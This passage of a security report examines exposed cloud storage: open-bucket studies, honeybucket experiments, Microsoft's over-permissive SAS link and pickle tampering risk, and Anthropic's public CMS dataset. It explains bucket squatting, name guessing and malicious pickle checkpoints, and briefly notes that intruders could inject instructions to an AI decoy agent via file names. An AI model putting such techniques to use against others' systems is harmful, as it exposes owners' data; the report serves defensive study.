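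This is weaker evidence of decline than it appears, because the researchers compared buckets of different ages at one time. Owners have had ten years to close or delete badly configured old buckets, so those that remain may be the better configured ones. A stranger can also make a writable bucket look recently updated by adding a file to it.

Cable and colleagues blame the complexity of Amazon's permissions, which covered more than 100 separate actions compared with 14 at Google. That is plausible, but having few settings doesn't help if one of them allows public writing. Alibaba offered only three settings for a bucket and had the highest share of writable ones, though in a tiny sample.

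New S3 buckets were already private by default when Continella and colleagues ran their scan, so most of the Amazon exposures in both studies probably began when an owner, or software acting for one, granted access. Both studies predate the stricter defaults Amazon introduced in 2023, so their percentages describe an earlier period.

### Counts from 2025 and 2026

Newer counts are larger but less informative, because they cover only open buckets. Cyble (2025), a security company with its own search tool, counted more than 660,000 exposed buckets at seven providers, up from 500,000 in August 2024. Zukas (2026), in *What's Inside the World's Open Buckets*, published by the company Mysterium VPN, counted 535,480 listable buckets at five providers in an index dated March 2026. More than two-thirds were at Amazon. According to SOCRadar, GrayhatWarfare's index listed just over 400,000 buckets in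 September 2023.

Cyble and Zukas covered different providers, and Cyble counted 200 billion files to Zukas's 19.6 billion, so the difference between their bucket counts doesn't show that the number of open buckets fell. The rise in Cyble's own count may reflect improvements in its search tool rather than more careless owners. These sources show that hundreds of thousands of buckets are still open, but none gives the number of private buckets, so they can't show whether the share that is open has fallen since 2023.

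Zukas's inventory includes 985,645 database exports and 685,047 files of types that usually hold passwords or keys. Like Cable and colleagues, he judged the files by name and type without opening them. He also calls all 19.6 billion files exposed, but in 2018 Continella and colleagues found readable files in only 81% of the listable buckets.

Amazon also ranked worst in a newer, different kind of comparison. CIO Dive reports that the security company Tenable found sensitive data in 16.7% of Amazon's buckets, 6.5% of Google's and 3.2% of Microsoft's in scans between October 2024 and March 2025. These differences could reflect what customers choose to store with each provider as much as how they set permissions.

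### Why an obscure name is weak protection

A sufficiently random name defeats guessing. Sixteen random letters and digits allow about 8 × 10<sup>24</sup> combinations, far too many for a scanner that has to check each one with the provider. But a random name leaks as easily as any other, and the owner can't change it afterwards. Google Cloud tells customers that bucket names are publicly visible and that anyone can probe for them. It recommends hard-to-guess names, but mainly to make it harder for strangers to reuse the names of deleted buckets.

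Attackers can also exploit a guessable name before the bucket exists. INCIBE's *CVE-2026-1727* (2026), a notice from Spain's national cybersecurity institute, describes a critical flaw in Agentspace, Google's service for running AI agents on company data. Agentspace used predictable bucket names for error logs and for temporary copies of imported data. An attacker could obtain sensitive information by creating those buckets before a customer first used the service, a technique known as bucket squatting. Google has fixed the flaw in all versions after 12 December 2025.

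Amazon addresses squatting with the newer kind of bucket name, which includes the customer's account number. AWS's *Amazon S3 introduces account regional namespaces for general purpose buckets* (2026) announced these names in March 2026 and lists predictability as a benefit. They are optional, though a company can require its staff to use them. An outsider who doesn't know the twelve-digit account number would have to try up to a trillion possibilities. But all of an account's buckets in one region share the same ending, so one leaked name reveals the ending of the others.

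Cable and colleagues published Stratosphere's code because they thought it would be of limited use to attackers, since Farsight and VirusTotal gave free access to their data only to verified academics. This restriction makes a large scan harder, but anyone can search GitHub for bucket names, and a person with one target may need only one leaked name to start from. They advised bucket owners to set permissions securely and not to rely on a name being hard to guess.

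## Honeybuckets: who looks for open storage and what they do

Researchers who guess bucket names usually look only at the file names. To find out what other visitors do, Izhikevich and colleagues opened 232 Amazon buckets in 2022, filled them with fake files and recorded every request. They call these honeybuckets, after the honeypot, a decoy computer used to attract and record intruders.

### Telling guesses from leaks

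The first experiment, a pilot with 112 buckets, began on 18 February 2022 and ran for six months. It used five kinds of bucket name, each to test a different way of searching, and a few more names for comparison.

| Kind of name | Buckets | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Organisation plus a keyword | 48 | teslaproduction |
| Random, 16 characters | 40 | q81osr2ba5wnid4g |
| Taken from one of three free name generators | 12 | lyncdiscover |
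| Cryptocurrency plus a keyword | 4 | ethereum-wallet |
| Sensitive or ordinary word | 4 | passport10 |
| Comparison names that no generator produces | 4 | dont-open |

Nobody could plausibly guess 16 random characters, so a visitor to one of those buckets must have found the name somewhere. The researchers leaked 20 of the random names, two in each of ten places, and kept the other 20 secret. The places included a GitHub page, a tweet, the code of a laboratory's website, an unsent Gmail draft and DNS lookups through five operators. Anyone who visited both buckets whose names were leaked in the same place had almost certainly found the names there.

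The researchers never published the organisations' names, so the first visitor to each of those buckets had to guess the bucket's name. Later visitors could have taken the name from an earlier visitor's DNS lookup, but this was probably rare, since nobody visited the buckets whose names were leaked through DNS.

Each bucket held the same nine files: a client list with invented social security numbers, three mail files, a private key for logging in to a server, a cryptocurrency wallet, a small Java program and two README files, one of them empty. Anyone could list and download the files or add new ones. Visitors couldn't delete the originals, but the researchers could see whether anyone tried.

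### Which names drew visitors

The first visitor listed the files in walmartdownload 40 minutes after the buckets opened. Over the six months, 6,567 internet addresses sent at least one request. The table gives the averages for each bucket.

| Kind of name | Addresses in six months | Addresses per day |
|---|---|---|
| Company | 195 | 1.63 |
| University | 134 | 1.27 |
| Government body | 100 | 1.08 |
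| Ordinary word | 75 | 0.95 |
| Sensitive word | 44 | 0.74 |
| Cryptocurrency | 28 | 0.56 |
| Random, leaked | 6 | 0.46 |
| Control | 1 | 0.44 |

Company names drew 32 times as many addresses as leaked random names in the six-month totals, but 3.5 times as many in the daily figures. The daily ratio is presumably smaller because the daily figures count an address again each day it returns.

Izhikevich and colleagues conclude that scanners favour companies, but without Tesla the companies' average would be much like that of the universities and government bodies. The paper's counts work out at 314 addresses per bucket for Tesla, 122 for Walmart and 114 for Tinder, compared with 136 for Stanford University and 111 for the FBI.

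Names from the free generators are missing from the table because the researchers counted visitors to those buckets differently. Their average of 13 addresses includes only visitors who tried all four names from the same tool. When every visitor is counted, the four names from one tool, which include www-download, drew an average of 262 addresses, more than the company names did. The researchers also write that a bucket called 612 drew fewer addresses than five of the six Tesla buckets, but in their own table 612 drew 446 addresses and only teslaproduction drew more. Scanners certainly try the names of well-known organisations, but the pilot doesn't establish that they prefer those names to short or common technical ones.

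The keyword after the organisation's name also affected how many addresses visited a bucket. Names ending in "production" attracted the most, while "private" and "security" attracted about as many as "public" and "download". Names ending in "hidden" attracted almost none. The bucket teslahidden had eight visitors in six months, most likely because few scanners have "hidden" on their word lists.

Some strangers did find the buckets through leaked names. The names hidden in the website's code drew visitors from 45 IP addresses, and those on Twitter drew visitors from 22. A later summary by Izhikevich and colleagues therefore overstates the result when it says that strangers find public buckets by guessing their names and not by finding their web addresses. The experiment also gave the leaked names little exposure, since the tweet came from a new account and each DNS name was looked up only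 once. A working bucket that supplies pictures to a popular website leaks its name far more often. For ethical reasons, the researchers avoided leaking any company's name, so the experiment can't show how many people would follow a leaked link to a bucket that looked valuable.

### What the visitors did

Counting each address once for every bucket it visited, 59% of visitors only checked that the bucket existed, and another 29% only listed its files. But more than 700 addresses tried to download something, and more than 100 uploaded files.

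The client list had the most downloads, 160 from 88 addresses. The private key had 117 and the empty README had 112, and the researchers found no statistically significant preference for any file. Many visitors seem to have taken whatever was there, perhaps with a program that copied everything.

Visitors uploaded 206 files, of which 188 were empty and may have been tests of whether uploading worked. Two others contained warnings to the owner that the bucket was public. Four different malicious files appeared in 16 buckets. One opened a reverse shell, which lets a remote attacker give commands to the computer that runs it. Two contained code to send a computer's list of user accounts to the uploader, and the fourth redirected whoever opened it to a suspicious website. Such files do no harm until somebody opens or runs them, so the danger depends on how the owner's staff and software handle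 unfamiliar files.

Visitors found the buckets much faster than they exploited them. The first upload with any content came after ten days and was one of the two warnings. The first successful download came after 27 days, from tesladownload, and the average wait for a first download was 78 days. Only one visitor tried to delete one of the nine original files, on day 134. An owner who notices an open bucket within a few days therefore has a fair chance of closing it before anyone copies the contents. However, the 78-day figure is an average over decoys, and a bucket with a famous name may be copied sooner.

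Nearly all the visitors were anonymous. A few used AWS accounts with names such as "s3bug" and "pudsec", which suggests they were looking for bug bounties, the rewards some companies pay for reports of security flaws. From the pilot alone, it was hard to tell bounty hunters from thieves, because both might download a file to see what it contained.

### Following visitors to a second server

The second experiment was designed to separate them. For a month from 2 October 2022, Izhikevich and colleagues ran 120 buckets named after 60 Fortune 500 companies. Each bucket held encrypted fake financial data and a readable document saying the decryption key was on another server, which was also a decoy. The document gave a username and most of a password for that server. It said the server belonged to a contractor and told readers to add their own three-digit code to the password, or to email if they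 didn't have one.

The document's name and the password changed every hour, so the researchers could link addresses that belonged to the same visitor. Suppose one address lists the files at noon, and another address, which has never listed them, requests the noon document. The file name must have come from someone who listed the bucket during that hour. If only one address listed it in that hour, the researchers treated the two addresses as one actor. They also used "actor" for people who share or sell information to each other.

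One such actor listed the bucket oracledownload on 30 October. Almost a day later, a second address requested the document by its old name, which no longer existed. Within ten seconds a third address listed the bucket again, and a fourth then downloaded the new document. Five minutes later, the first address tried to log in to the server with the new password.

About 95% of the 1,228 addresses each appeared to be the only one its actor used, while one actor used 45. The 95% figure is probably too high because the method can link two addresses only if one of them requests a document or uses a password. It can't connect visitors who merely check that buckets exist.

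The document was downloaded from 182 IP addresses, and eight actors tried to log in to the server. Five tried no more than eight passwords each. The other three each tried all 1,000 possible codes, which accounts for nearly all of the roughly 3,000 attempts. Only one visitor emailed, to report that a bucket named after the insurer USAA was public, and then sent three more messages asking for a reward.

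The researchers class all eight as malicious, whatever their motives, because the document made clear that the server belonged to someone else. But one used a security-testing company's addresses, and another came from the network of TIAA, a financial company whose name was on two of the buckets. These two may have been investigating what they took to be a real leak, though that wouldn't have given them permission to log in. The evidence of criminal intent is much stronger for the three who tried every code, because they had read the instructions, understood that they lacked the code, and set out to guess it.

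### Which companies attract scanners

Half of the 60 companies had a vulnerability disclosure programme, a published way for outsiders to report security flaws. Their buckets drew an average of 17.8 addresses, compared with 10.8 for the other companies, and six of the eight actors who tried to log in had found the password in one of these buckets. Izhikevich and colleagues suggest that the prospect of a reward may attract scanners. They also say that companies with valuable online property, or a history of attacks, may be more likely to start a programme. The experiment can't separate these explanations, so its results don't give a company a reason to close its programme.

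Technology companies drew 28.2 addresses per bucket, compared with 16.2 for healthcare companies. But three of the eight technology companies, Oracle, Intuit and Nvidia, account for nearly four-fifths of that traffic. The buckets of the other five averaged about ten addresses, slightly fewer than those of companies without a disclosure programme. The most visited buckets were named after American Express, and a company's rank on the Fortune 500 made no difference. Scanners seem to target particular companies more than whole industries.

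### Other decoys

Cable and colleagues had run a smaller test in October 2020 to see whether anyone was scanning. They created 35 buckets on each of Amazon, Google and Alibaba, using the same names on all three, and let anyone read from and write to them. Most of the names were random strings, but five were English words and five were combinations such as "Stanford-production". They posted five of the longest random names on GitHub.

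Strangers began visiting the decoy buckets within 24 hours. By January 2021 the buckets had received 563 requests, and Amazon's received more than four times as many as the other providers'. About 11% came through Tor, a network that hides the user's address. Nobody uploaded anything, but some visitors checked what permissions they had. Izhikevich and colleagues describe the decoys as empty, which may be one reason visitors did so little with them. After four months, Amazon warned the researchers that their buckets were public, but Google and Alibaba never did.

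Strangers also write to real buckets. Cable and colleagues looked for identical files across the public buckets they had found and identified 7,475 warning messages in 4,769 buckets, about 3% of the total. Most of the people who left them presumably meant well, but a thief could have used the same write permission.

The *2023 Honeypotting in the Cloud Report* (2023) describes a test by Orca Security, which sells cloud protection. Somebody opened the company's S3 bucket after an hour, and somebody used the access keys planted there after eight hours. The first login attempt in the honeybucket study took much longer, 16 days. An AWS key may be a better lure because a program can recognise and try one automatically, whereas a person had to read the honeybucket document.

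### The risk to an AI company's bucket

None of the honeybuckets held model weights or training data, and none were named after a company known mainly for AI models. The closest was Nvidia, which makes the chips used to train many of those models. The two buckets named after Nvidia each drew visits from 44 addresses in a month, about three times the average for all 120 buckets. This was just before ChatGPT's release in November 2022, and scanners have probably added the names of AI companies to their lists since then. A famous AI company could reasonably expect a visit to a bucket with a name like "companyproduction" within days, and possibly within an hour.

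The risk to a little-known start-up such as Fernwood is much less certain, because every organisation in both experiments was large or well known. A scanner with a fixed list of famous names wouldn't try "fernwood", but someone interested in the company easily could.

The experiments also can't show whether a visitor would take a model. A large model takes much longer to copy than a client list, and a visitor would have to recognise its value. Visitors who copy everything might take it anyway, or give up when they saw its size. Researchers could test this by putting a fake model file in half of a set of similarly named buckets.

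More recent AI-themed decoys have been servers that run models, and they attract a different kind of search. Security Boulevard's *Attackers Probing Popular LLMs Looking for Access to APIs* (2026) reports that the security company GreyNoise's decoys recorded 91,403 attack sessions between October 2025 and January 2026. One campaign looked for servers that might give access to commercial models and produced 80,469 of those sessions in 11 days. Zenity Labs' *Scanning for AI* describes similar traffic from February to June 2026, in which visitors mostly checked whether a server was running and which models it offered.

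Zenity's *Proof Over Prediction* reports that attackers used exposed AI services to run their own agents against other targets, at the owner's expense. Wiz's *Inside 90 days of attacks on AI infrastructure* found attackers with tools adapted to particular AI programs. These studies are good evidence that criminals look for AI systems, but they provide little evidence about buckets. The attackers wanted to use a running model, which is easier than stealing its weights and finding the hardware to run them. They could also find the servers by trying internet addresses on predictable ports, without having to guess a name as they would for a bucket.

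### Advice to owners and providers

Izhikevich and colleagues advise owners first to make any bucket with sensitive contents private. They also advise organisations to keep a list of their buckets, check it regularly, and search for buckets with obvious names that include the organisation's own name. This search could find buckets that an employee or contractor created without telling the security team. They suggest that companies that look for forgotten buckets for clients should focus on the kinds of organisation that scanners target most.

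An earlier version of Izhikevich and colleagues' paper recommended hard-to-guess names such as "usaa-production-16219531". The published version no longer lists this as a separate recommendation and only notes that scanners were less likely to find such names.

An owner can also use a decoy as an alarm. Manivannan and Alharthi (2026), in *Agentic Cloud Decoys*, connected a decoy bucket to an AI agent that investigates whoever touches it. The agent fully reconstructed nine of ten staged intrusions and produced its reports in four to five minutes. Such an alarm would work best on a private bucket, where only someone with stolen credentials could set it off. A public bucket with a well-known name would attract scanners almost every day. Intruders could also slip instructions to the agent through the names of files they upload or request, a weakness the researchers haven't yet fixed.

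Izhikevich and colleagues want cloud providers to warn owners, because a provider can identify every public bucket and has each customer's email address. Amazon contacted the researchers about only four of their 232 buckets. Two of the reports it passed on were from people who had come across the buckets, including employees of a technology company who had searched for their employer's name.

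## Microsoft's AI researchers and the link that opened 38 terabytes

Microsoft's AI researchers exposed files in a private storage account by posting a signed link on GitHub. Because the account was private, nobody could have reached the files just by guessing a bucket name. Wiz's *38TB of data accidentally exposed by Microsoft AI researchers* describes how the security company found the link in June 2023 while searching the internet for misconfigured storage.

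The link was in robust-models-transfer, a repository where Microsoft's AI research division shared code and image-recognition models trained to resist small, deliberately misleading changes to a picture. The download instructions gave an Azure address ending in a shared access signature (SAS) token. The token also gave access to 38 terabytes of private files in the same storage account, including backups of two employees' computers. Anyone with the link could read, overwrite and delete files.

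### Three years on GitHub

Wiz gives these dates:

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 20 July 2020 | The link appears on GitHub, with an expiry date of 5 October 2021 |
| 6 October 2021 | A new expiry date appears: 6 October 2051 |
| 22 June 2023 | Wiz finds the link and reports it to Microsoft |
| 24 June 2023 | Microsoft disables the token |
| 7 July 2023 | A replacement for the token appears on GitHub |
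| 16 August 2023 | Microsoft finishes investigating the possible impact |
| 18 September 2023 | Both companies publish their accounts |

The day after the first token expired, the repository had a link that would work for another 30 years. The expiry was a natural time for the team to check what the link gave access to and who still needed it.

Wiz describes this as an update to the expiry date, but the token's signature covers that date, so somebody must have created a new token. Wiz doesn't say whether the first token also gave full access. The link therefore gave full access for at least 20 months, and for almost three years if the first token did too.

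### What is in a SAS token

Suppose Fernwood, the invented start-up, keeps some of its files on Azure and wants to share one model with a partner. An engineer creates an account SAS, the type that Microsoft's researchers used. The token is the part of the link after the question mark:

```
sv=2022-11-02&ss=b&srt=sco&sp=rl&st=2026-12-01T09:00:00Z
&se=2026-12-08T09:00:00Z&spr=https&sig=<signature>
```

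Microsoft's *Create an account SAS* explains each part:

| Part | Meaning |
|---|---|
| sv | The version of Azure's rules that applies |
| ss=b | The token works for blob storage only |
| srt=sco | It covers the service as a whole, its containers and its objects |
| sp=rl | The holder may read and list |
| st and se | The start and expiry times, here a week apart |
| spr=https | The holder must use an encrypted connection |
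| sig | The signature |

Adding "w" to the permissions would let the holder overwrite files, and adding "d" would let the holder delete them.

None of these fields specifies a container or a file, so an account SAS that lets someone read one blob lets them read every blob in the account. Fernwood's engineer meant to share a model, but her partner can also list the other containers, find the customer database and download it. Microsoft's researchers couldn't have limited this type of token to the models, but they could have left out permission to list, write and delete, which would have made the private files much harder to find and impossible to change.

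Signing the token requires the account key, a secret that gives full access to the storage account. According to Wiz, when the engineer uses Azure's web portal, her browser downloads the key and signs the token. The browser joins the account's name and the chosen settings into one piece of text, then uses the key to compute a code from that text with HMAC-SHA256. Nobody can feasibly produce the right code without the key.

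When the partner opens the link, Azure recomputes the code with its own copy of the key. If the two codes match, Azure checks that the token is still valid and that it permits the request. The partner can't extend the link by editing the expiry date, because the code would no longer match.

The engineer signs the token on their own machine, so Azure keeps no record that it exists. An administrator can't look up how many tokens people have made or where they have sent them. A company can pay to log requests to the account, but a token appears in the logs only once somebody uses it. If the link is on a popular download page, a thief's requests will be mixed with everyone else's.

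Azure has no list of account SAS tokens from which the owner could delete one. To revoke a token before it expires, the owner has to replace the account key used to sign it, which also disables every other token signed with that key. A company that relies on many such links may therefore hesitate to revoke one. Microsoft disabled its researchers' token within two days of Wiz's report.

### Account, service and user delegation tokens

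Microsoft's *Delegate access by using a shared access signature* compares the account SAS with Azure's two narrower types of token. The table shows how they differ for blob storage.

| | Account SAS | Service SAS | User delegation SAS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signed with | Account key | Account key | Temporary key tied to the creator's login |
| Widest reach | Every container in the account | One container | One container |
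| Longest life | No built-in limit | No built-in limit | Seven days |
| How to revoke it | Replace the account key | Delete its stored access policy, if it has one | Remove the creator's own access |

A stored access policy is a set of terms that the owner keeps on Azure and a link can refer to. The owner can change or delete the policy without replacing the key. According to Microsoft's *Define a stored access policy*, a container can have up to five policies, and changes can take 30 seconds to apply.

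Owners can revoke SAS access to one container without replacing the account's keys if the link is a service SAS with a stored policy. Microsoft (2023) mentioned this option in its account of the incident, but it would not have helped with the researchers' link, which was an account SAS and couldn't use a stored policy.

A user delegation SAS would have prevented most of the damage. Microsoft's *Create a user delegation SAS* explains that the holder never gets more access than the creator has and can't list the account's containers. A stranger with such a link to the models couldn't have found or opened the backups.

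But it would have been an awkward way to publish models, because somebody would have had to post a new link every week. After the incident, Microsoft recommended that all SAS links expire within an hour, which makes them unsuitable for a permanent download page.

### Why a scan would have missed it

A scanner that tests storage without logging in would have reported the account as closed, because the account would have refused a request without the token. An administrator checking the account's public-access settings would have reached the same conclusion. Wiz notes that the account "would still seem completely private" on inspection.

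To find such links, someone has to search the places where people post them, such as public code. Each link's permissions and expiry date are in plain text, so a program can flag write access or a 2051 expiry date without opening any of the stored files.

Microsoft was already running searches of this kind. GitHub's service for finding secrets in public code looked for SAS links to sensitive content, such as private keys and disk images. Microsoft also rescanned the full history of its own public repositories and found the researchers' link, but it was wrongly marked as a false alarm. The company says it has fixed the cause but doesn't explain what it was. Perhaps the alert looked mistaken to anyone who didn't read the permissions, because the link was supposed to be public. Microsoft has since extended the GitHub check to any SAS token that grants too many permissions or lasts too long.

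Outsiders have found other Microsoft tokens with too much access. Trend Micro's *ZDI-23-1527 and ZDI-23-1528* describes some that could have let an attacker replace releases of PC Manager, a Microsoft program for maintaining Windows computers. Trend Micro also relays Microsoft's request that researchers report a suspicious token without using it. An outsider who followed this request could have reported the GitHub link from its text alone, but couldn't have found out that it exposed 38 terabytes.

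### How a stranger could have tampered with the models

The permission to overwrite files may have been more dangerous than the leak, because the repository's instructions had people download model files and load them with a script. The files were checkpoints in a format that uses pickle, Python's built-in way to save objects. Wiz attributes the format to Google's TensorFlow library. This looks like a mistake, since robustness, a library that restores such checkpoints, is built on PyTorch. But PyTorch commonly uses pickle, so the danger is still real.

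In *PickleBall*, Kellas, Li and colleagues (2025) explain why loading a pickle file is risky. The file contains instructions that Python follows to rebuild the saved object, and some of them import a function and call it. Complicated objects may need this, but the file can name almost any function, including one that runs commands on the computer. Python follows the instructions while loading the file, before the user has done anything with the model.

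An attacker with Microsoft's link could have replaced a checkpoint with one that contained hostile code. A researcher who followed the instructions would have downloaded it from Microsoft's own storage. Loading it would have run the code with the researcher's access to files, passwords and cloud accounts. The model would still have loaded as usual and might have worked perfectly.

The attack would have reached only people who loaded a file after the attacker had changed it, although Wiz writes that every user who trusted the repository would have been infected. Neither company reports that anyone tampered with a model, but Microsoft doesn't mention the model files in its account or say whether anyone checked them. The researchers could have made tampering easier to detect by publishing a checksum for each file, a short code computed from its contents. The link gave no access to GitHub, so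 an attacker couldn't have used it to change checksums published there.

### What safer formats change

Safetensors, a format that Hugging Face released in 2022, stores model weights without any executable code. Hugging Face's *Safetensors is Joining the PyTorch Foundation* (2026) describes a file with a header of up to 100 megabytes, which contains the layout of the numbers, followed by the numbers. EleutherAI's *Audit shows that safetensors is safe and ready to become the default* reports a favourable outside review.

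If Microsoft's researchers had used such a format, a stranger could still have swapped in sabotaged weights, for example to make a model misclassify certain pictures. But loading the file wouldn't have given the stranger control of anyone's computer.

Safetensors is now the default format for sharing models on Hugging Face, but many older pickle files remain. In March 2025, Kellas and colleagues found pickle models in 44.9% of the site's repositories with at least 1,000 downloads a month. Those repositories had 2.1 billion downloads a month, but about 1.7 billion were from repositories that also offered Safetensors, so many may not have involved a pickle file.

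PyTorch has also made pickle safer by having its loader, since version 2.6, reject by default any file that calls functions outside a short approved list. Kellas and colleagues examined 1,426 popular repositories that offered only pickle models, and 15.4% had at least one model that this loader would reject. Some software libraries turn the protection off to keep their models working.

Hugging Face also runs several scanners that warn users about suspicious pickle files, according to *PickleFuzzer* (2026). But Kellas and colleagues built two malicious models that got past two leading scanners.

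### How serious the leak was

Wiz reported that the exposed data included more than 30,000 internal Microsoft Teams messages from 359 Microsoft employees, passwords to Microsoft services, and secret keys. Microsoft said the data included backups from two former employees and their Teams messages with colleagues. It said the leak exposed no customer data and put no other internal services at risk.

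These descriptions of the messages are compatible, because two people can exchange messages with hundreds of colleagues over several years. The passwords and keys are harder to reconcile with Microsoft's reassurance. They may have stopped working when the two employees left, or Microsoft may have changed them after Wiz's report, but Microsoft doesn't mention them in its account.

TechTarget quotes Shir Tamari, a researcher at Wiz, as saying that the exposure could have been "discovered and exploited by practically anyone." That is fair, since the link was on a public page. It is unknown whether anyone other than Wiz did exploit it. Detailed storage logs might have shown this, but Azure records them only if the owner has turned them on, and Microsoft doesn't say whether its researchers had.

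The size of the leak is a poor measure of its harm, because neither company describes most of the files and a few working passwords could have done more damage than terabytes of experimental data. On the public evidence, the leak seriously breached employees' privacy and could have led to much worse, but Microsoft's statement that customers lost nothing is plausible.

### What Azure has changed since

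Microsoft said in 2023 that SAS tokens had no vulnerability, which was right in a narrow sense, because the researchers' token gave exactly the access its settings specified. Wiz blamed the account SAS itself, because people can create one that lasts almost forever without anyone else knowing. Microsoft's later changes address part of that criticism.

The most relevant change concerns how long tokens can last. The owner of a storage account can set a maximum lifetime for its tokens. In November 2024, Microsoft's *Configure an expiration policy for shared access signatures* still called this a "recommended upper limit". By May 2026, Microsoft also offered a "Block" option, which makes Azure refuse any account SAS that has a longer lifetime or no start date. This would have stopped the 30-year link. But the owner has to set a limit and choose to block, because by default Azure only logs the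 use of such tokens and lets the requests through.

Owners can also block every token signed with an account key. Microsoft's *Prevent Shared Key authorization for an Azure Storage account* (May 2021) announced this setting five months before the researchers renewed their link. According to a Microsoft guide from December 2025, Azure still accepts account keys unless the owner disables them. Doing so can break other Azure services that depend on the keys, which may be why Microsoft hasn't changed the default.

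Most of the other improvements are to user delegation tokens:

- In January 2026, ellievail (2026), in *User delegation SAS for Azure Tables, Azure Files, and Azure Queues*, announced that Microsoft was extending them beyond blob storage.
- In February, ellievail (2026), in *Restrict usage of user delegation SAS to an Entra ID identity*, introduced a preview of tokens that work only for one named user, who has to log in. A stranger who found such a link on GitHub couldn't use it.
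- In April, despindola (2026), in *Prefix-scoped access for User Delegation SAS is now generally available*, announced tokens that open a single folder within a container.

These tokens are much better for sharing files with a known partner, but their seven-day limit makes them unsuitable for a team that wants to offer a model to the public for years.

### A separate account for public files

Separate storage accounts, which Microsoft recommends for public containers, also limit the damage from signed links. Wiz advises organisations to use a dedicated account for all the files they share with outsiders. CybersecAsia reports that Wiz's co-founder, Ami Luttwak, advises never using SAS links to share files from a private account.

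The simplest way to offer a permanent download is a container in the separate account that anyone can read without a token. It would have been safer than the researchers' link, because strangers could have read only the files in that container and couldn't have changed them. An ordinary scan would also have shown that it was open. Azure now turns off anonymous access on new accounts by default (Chakraborti, 2023, *Azure Storage updating some default security settings on new accounts*), so the owner has to enable it first. A hurried team could skip that step by using a long-lived signed link, which would be harder to notice.

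Keeping the models in a separate account doesn't protect them from tampering if the link to that account allows writing. The researchers' models are now on Hugging Face, where visitors can download them but can't overwrite them. The upload history of *robust-imagenet-models* (2023), from MIT's Madry Lab, shows that the models were uploaded, still as .ckpt files, on 7 July 2023, the day the token on GitHub was replaced.

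## Anthropic's unpublished drafts and a store that was public by default

Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude AI models, used a system for its website that made uploaded files public unless someone marked them private. Microsoft's files, by contrast, were private until somebody created a link to them. In March 2026, outsiders found close to 3,000 unpublished items in Anthropic's store, including a draft announcement of a new model, Claude Mythos. The store held material for the website, and the leak exposed no model weights or training data.

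### What outsiders found

Nolan (2026) broke the story in Fortune on 26 March, in *Anthropic left details of an unreleased model*. Fortune had asked Alexandre Pauwels, a security researcher at the University of Cambridge, to assess the material, and he produced the count of nearly 3,000. Nolan's second report, *Anthropic acknowledges testing new AI model representing ‘step change’ in capabilities* (2026), adds that Roy Paz of the security company LayerX had found the documents separately.

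Many of the items were banners, logos and other leftovers from old blog posts. Others were more sensitive, including a PDF describing an invitation-only retreat in the English countryside for the heads of European companies and an image whose title mentioned an employee's parental leave. The draft announcement said that Mythos posed unprecedented cybersecurity risks and that Anthropic planned to give defenders early access. After Fortune asked about it, the company confirmed that it was testing a new model with a small group of customers.

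Anthropic blamed "human error in the CMS configuration". A CMS, or content management system, is software for writing and publishing web pages. Anthropic's came from an outside supplier. The company described the material as early drafts that did not involve its "core infrastructure, AI systems, customer data, or security architecture". It also said that its own AI tools were not involved in the mistake.

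### How the content store worked

Fortune didn't name the software, but *How the Claude Mythos leak happened*, a blogger's technical reconstruction on iter.ca, identifies it as Sanity from the image addresses on Anthropic's website. Sanity stores text and files but leaves page design to its customers. When a customer's staff write a post, Sanity saves it as a structured document. The customer's web server later requests the document and puts its text into a page template.

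Sanity calls a collection of documents a dataset. If the dataset is public, anyone can send it the same kind of request as the web server, without logging in. An archived copy of the leaked announcement contains the query that fetched it:

```
*[_id == "featureMythos"][0]
```

The asterisk stands for every document in the dataset. The first pair of brackets selects the document with that identifier, and the zero picks the first match. Somebody who didn't know the identifier could have sent the asterisk alone to request every document. A public dataset therefore lets strangers find documents as well as read them, which on S3 takes two separate permissions. The blogger asked Claude to try some requests without a login, and it retrieved the content of Anthropic's site.

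According to Sanity's *Keeping your data safe*, a request without a login can read only those documents in a public dataset whose identifiers contain no dot. Sanity hides unfinished posts by giving them identifiers that start with "drafts." But anyone who has an uploaded file's address can download it, even if the dataset is private. A private dataset does stop strangers from looking the address up, and they couldn't realistically guess it either, because it includes a code computed from the file's contents.

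If Fernwood, the invented start-up, kept its blog in Sanity, a stranger's access would look like this:

| Item | In a public dataset | In a private dataset |
|---|---|---|
| Post that Sanity has saved as a draft | Hidden | Hidden |
| Post published in Sanity but not shown on the website | Anyone can find and read it | Hidden |
| Uploaded picture or PDF | Anyone can find and download it | Anyone with the address can download it |

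The Mythos announcement was a draft in the everyday sense, but its identifier has no dot. The blogger infers that Anthropic had published it inside Sanity without adding the code to display it on the website. The identifier fits this explanation, though Anthropic hasn't confirmed it. The blogger also speculates that the finder was watching a live feed of changes to the store, which is less convincing because the document was last edited on 13 March, almost two weeks before the leak.

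Closing the store apparently took two attempts. Nolan reports that on the Thursday Anthropic stopped the public from searching it and retrieving documents, but that night the blogger could still send requests. The announcement was gone, presumably deleted by Anthropic, but Sanity keeps old versions of documents, by default for a year on its enterprise plans. The blogger retrieved one of these and emailed Anthropic at 10 p.m. The company replied nine minutes later, and by the next morning it had turned off all access without a login.

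### Human error or a bad default

Anthropic's drafts were in a content store rather than a bucket, and Sanity's software controls access to the stored files under its own rules. But the case shows the effect of a default more clearly than most open buckets do. The large storage providers now make new buckets private, so somebody has usually opened a public one, and it is hard to separate that person's mistake from the design of the settings. Anthropic's uploaded files were public without anyone having to change a setting.

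There is a reasonable case for blaming the staff. Anthropic called the exposure human error, and the security professionals who spoke to Fortune thought the company had forgotten to restrict some of the documents. Sanity explains the difference between public and private datasets in its documentation, and an owner can switch between them with one command. Someone at Anthropic may have chosen "public" when setting up the dataset. Public access is also a sensible default for software made to publish web pages, especially as some customers' pages fetch content directly from Sanity in the visitor's browser.

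But a system that relies on people remembering to mark files private will fail sooner or later. Suppose Fernwood's staff upload 3,000 confidential files to such a system and remember 99.9% of the time. They will expose three files on average, with only about a 5% chance of exposing none. They probably won't notice, because a wrongly public file causes no visible problem. If files were private by default, the usual mistake would be forgetting to publish a picture that belonged on a web page, and somebody would soon see the gap and fix it.

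It isn't clear that the Anthropic staff who uploaded the files could have made them private. Nolan writes that users could mark each file private, but according to Sanity's documentation, this is possible only for files in its Media Library, not for ordinary files in a dataset. If Anthropic's were ordinary files, only the person who configured the dataset could have prevented the exposure.

Anthropic didn't need its dataset to be public, which is the best evidence against Sanity's default. According to the blogger, Anthropic's own server fetches the website's content, so visitors' browsers never query Sanity directly. The site could have run on a private dataset from the beginning, and if Sanity had made datasets private by default, nobody would have had much reason to make this one public.

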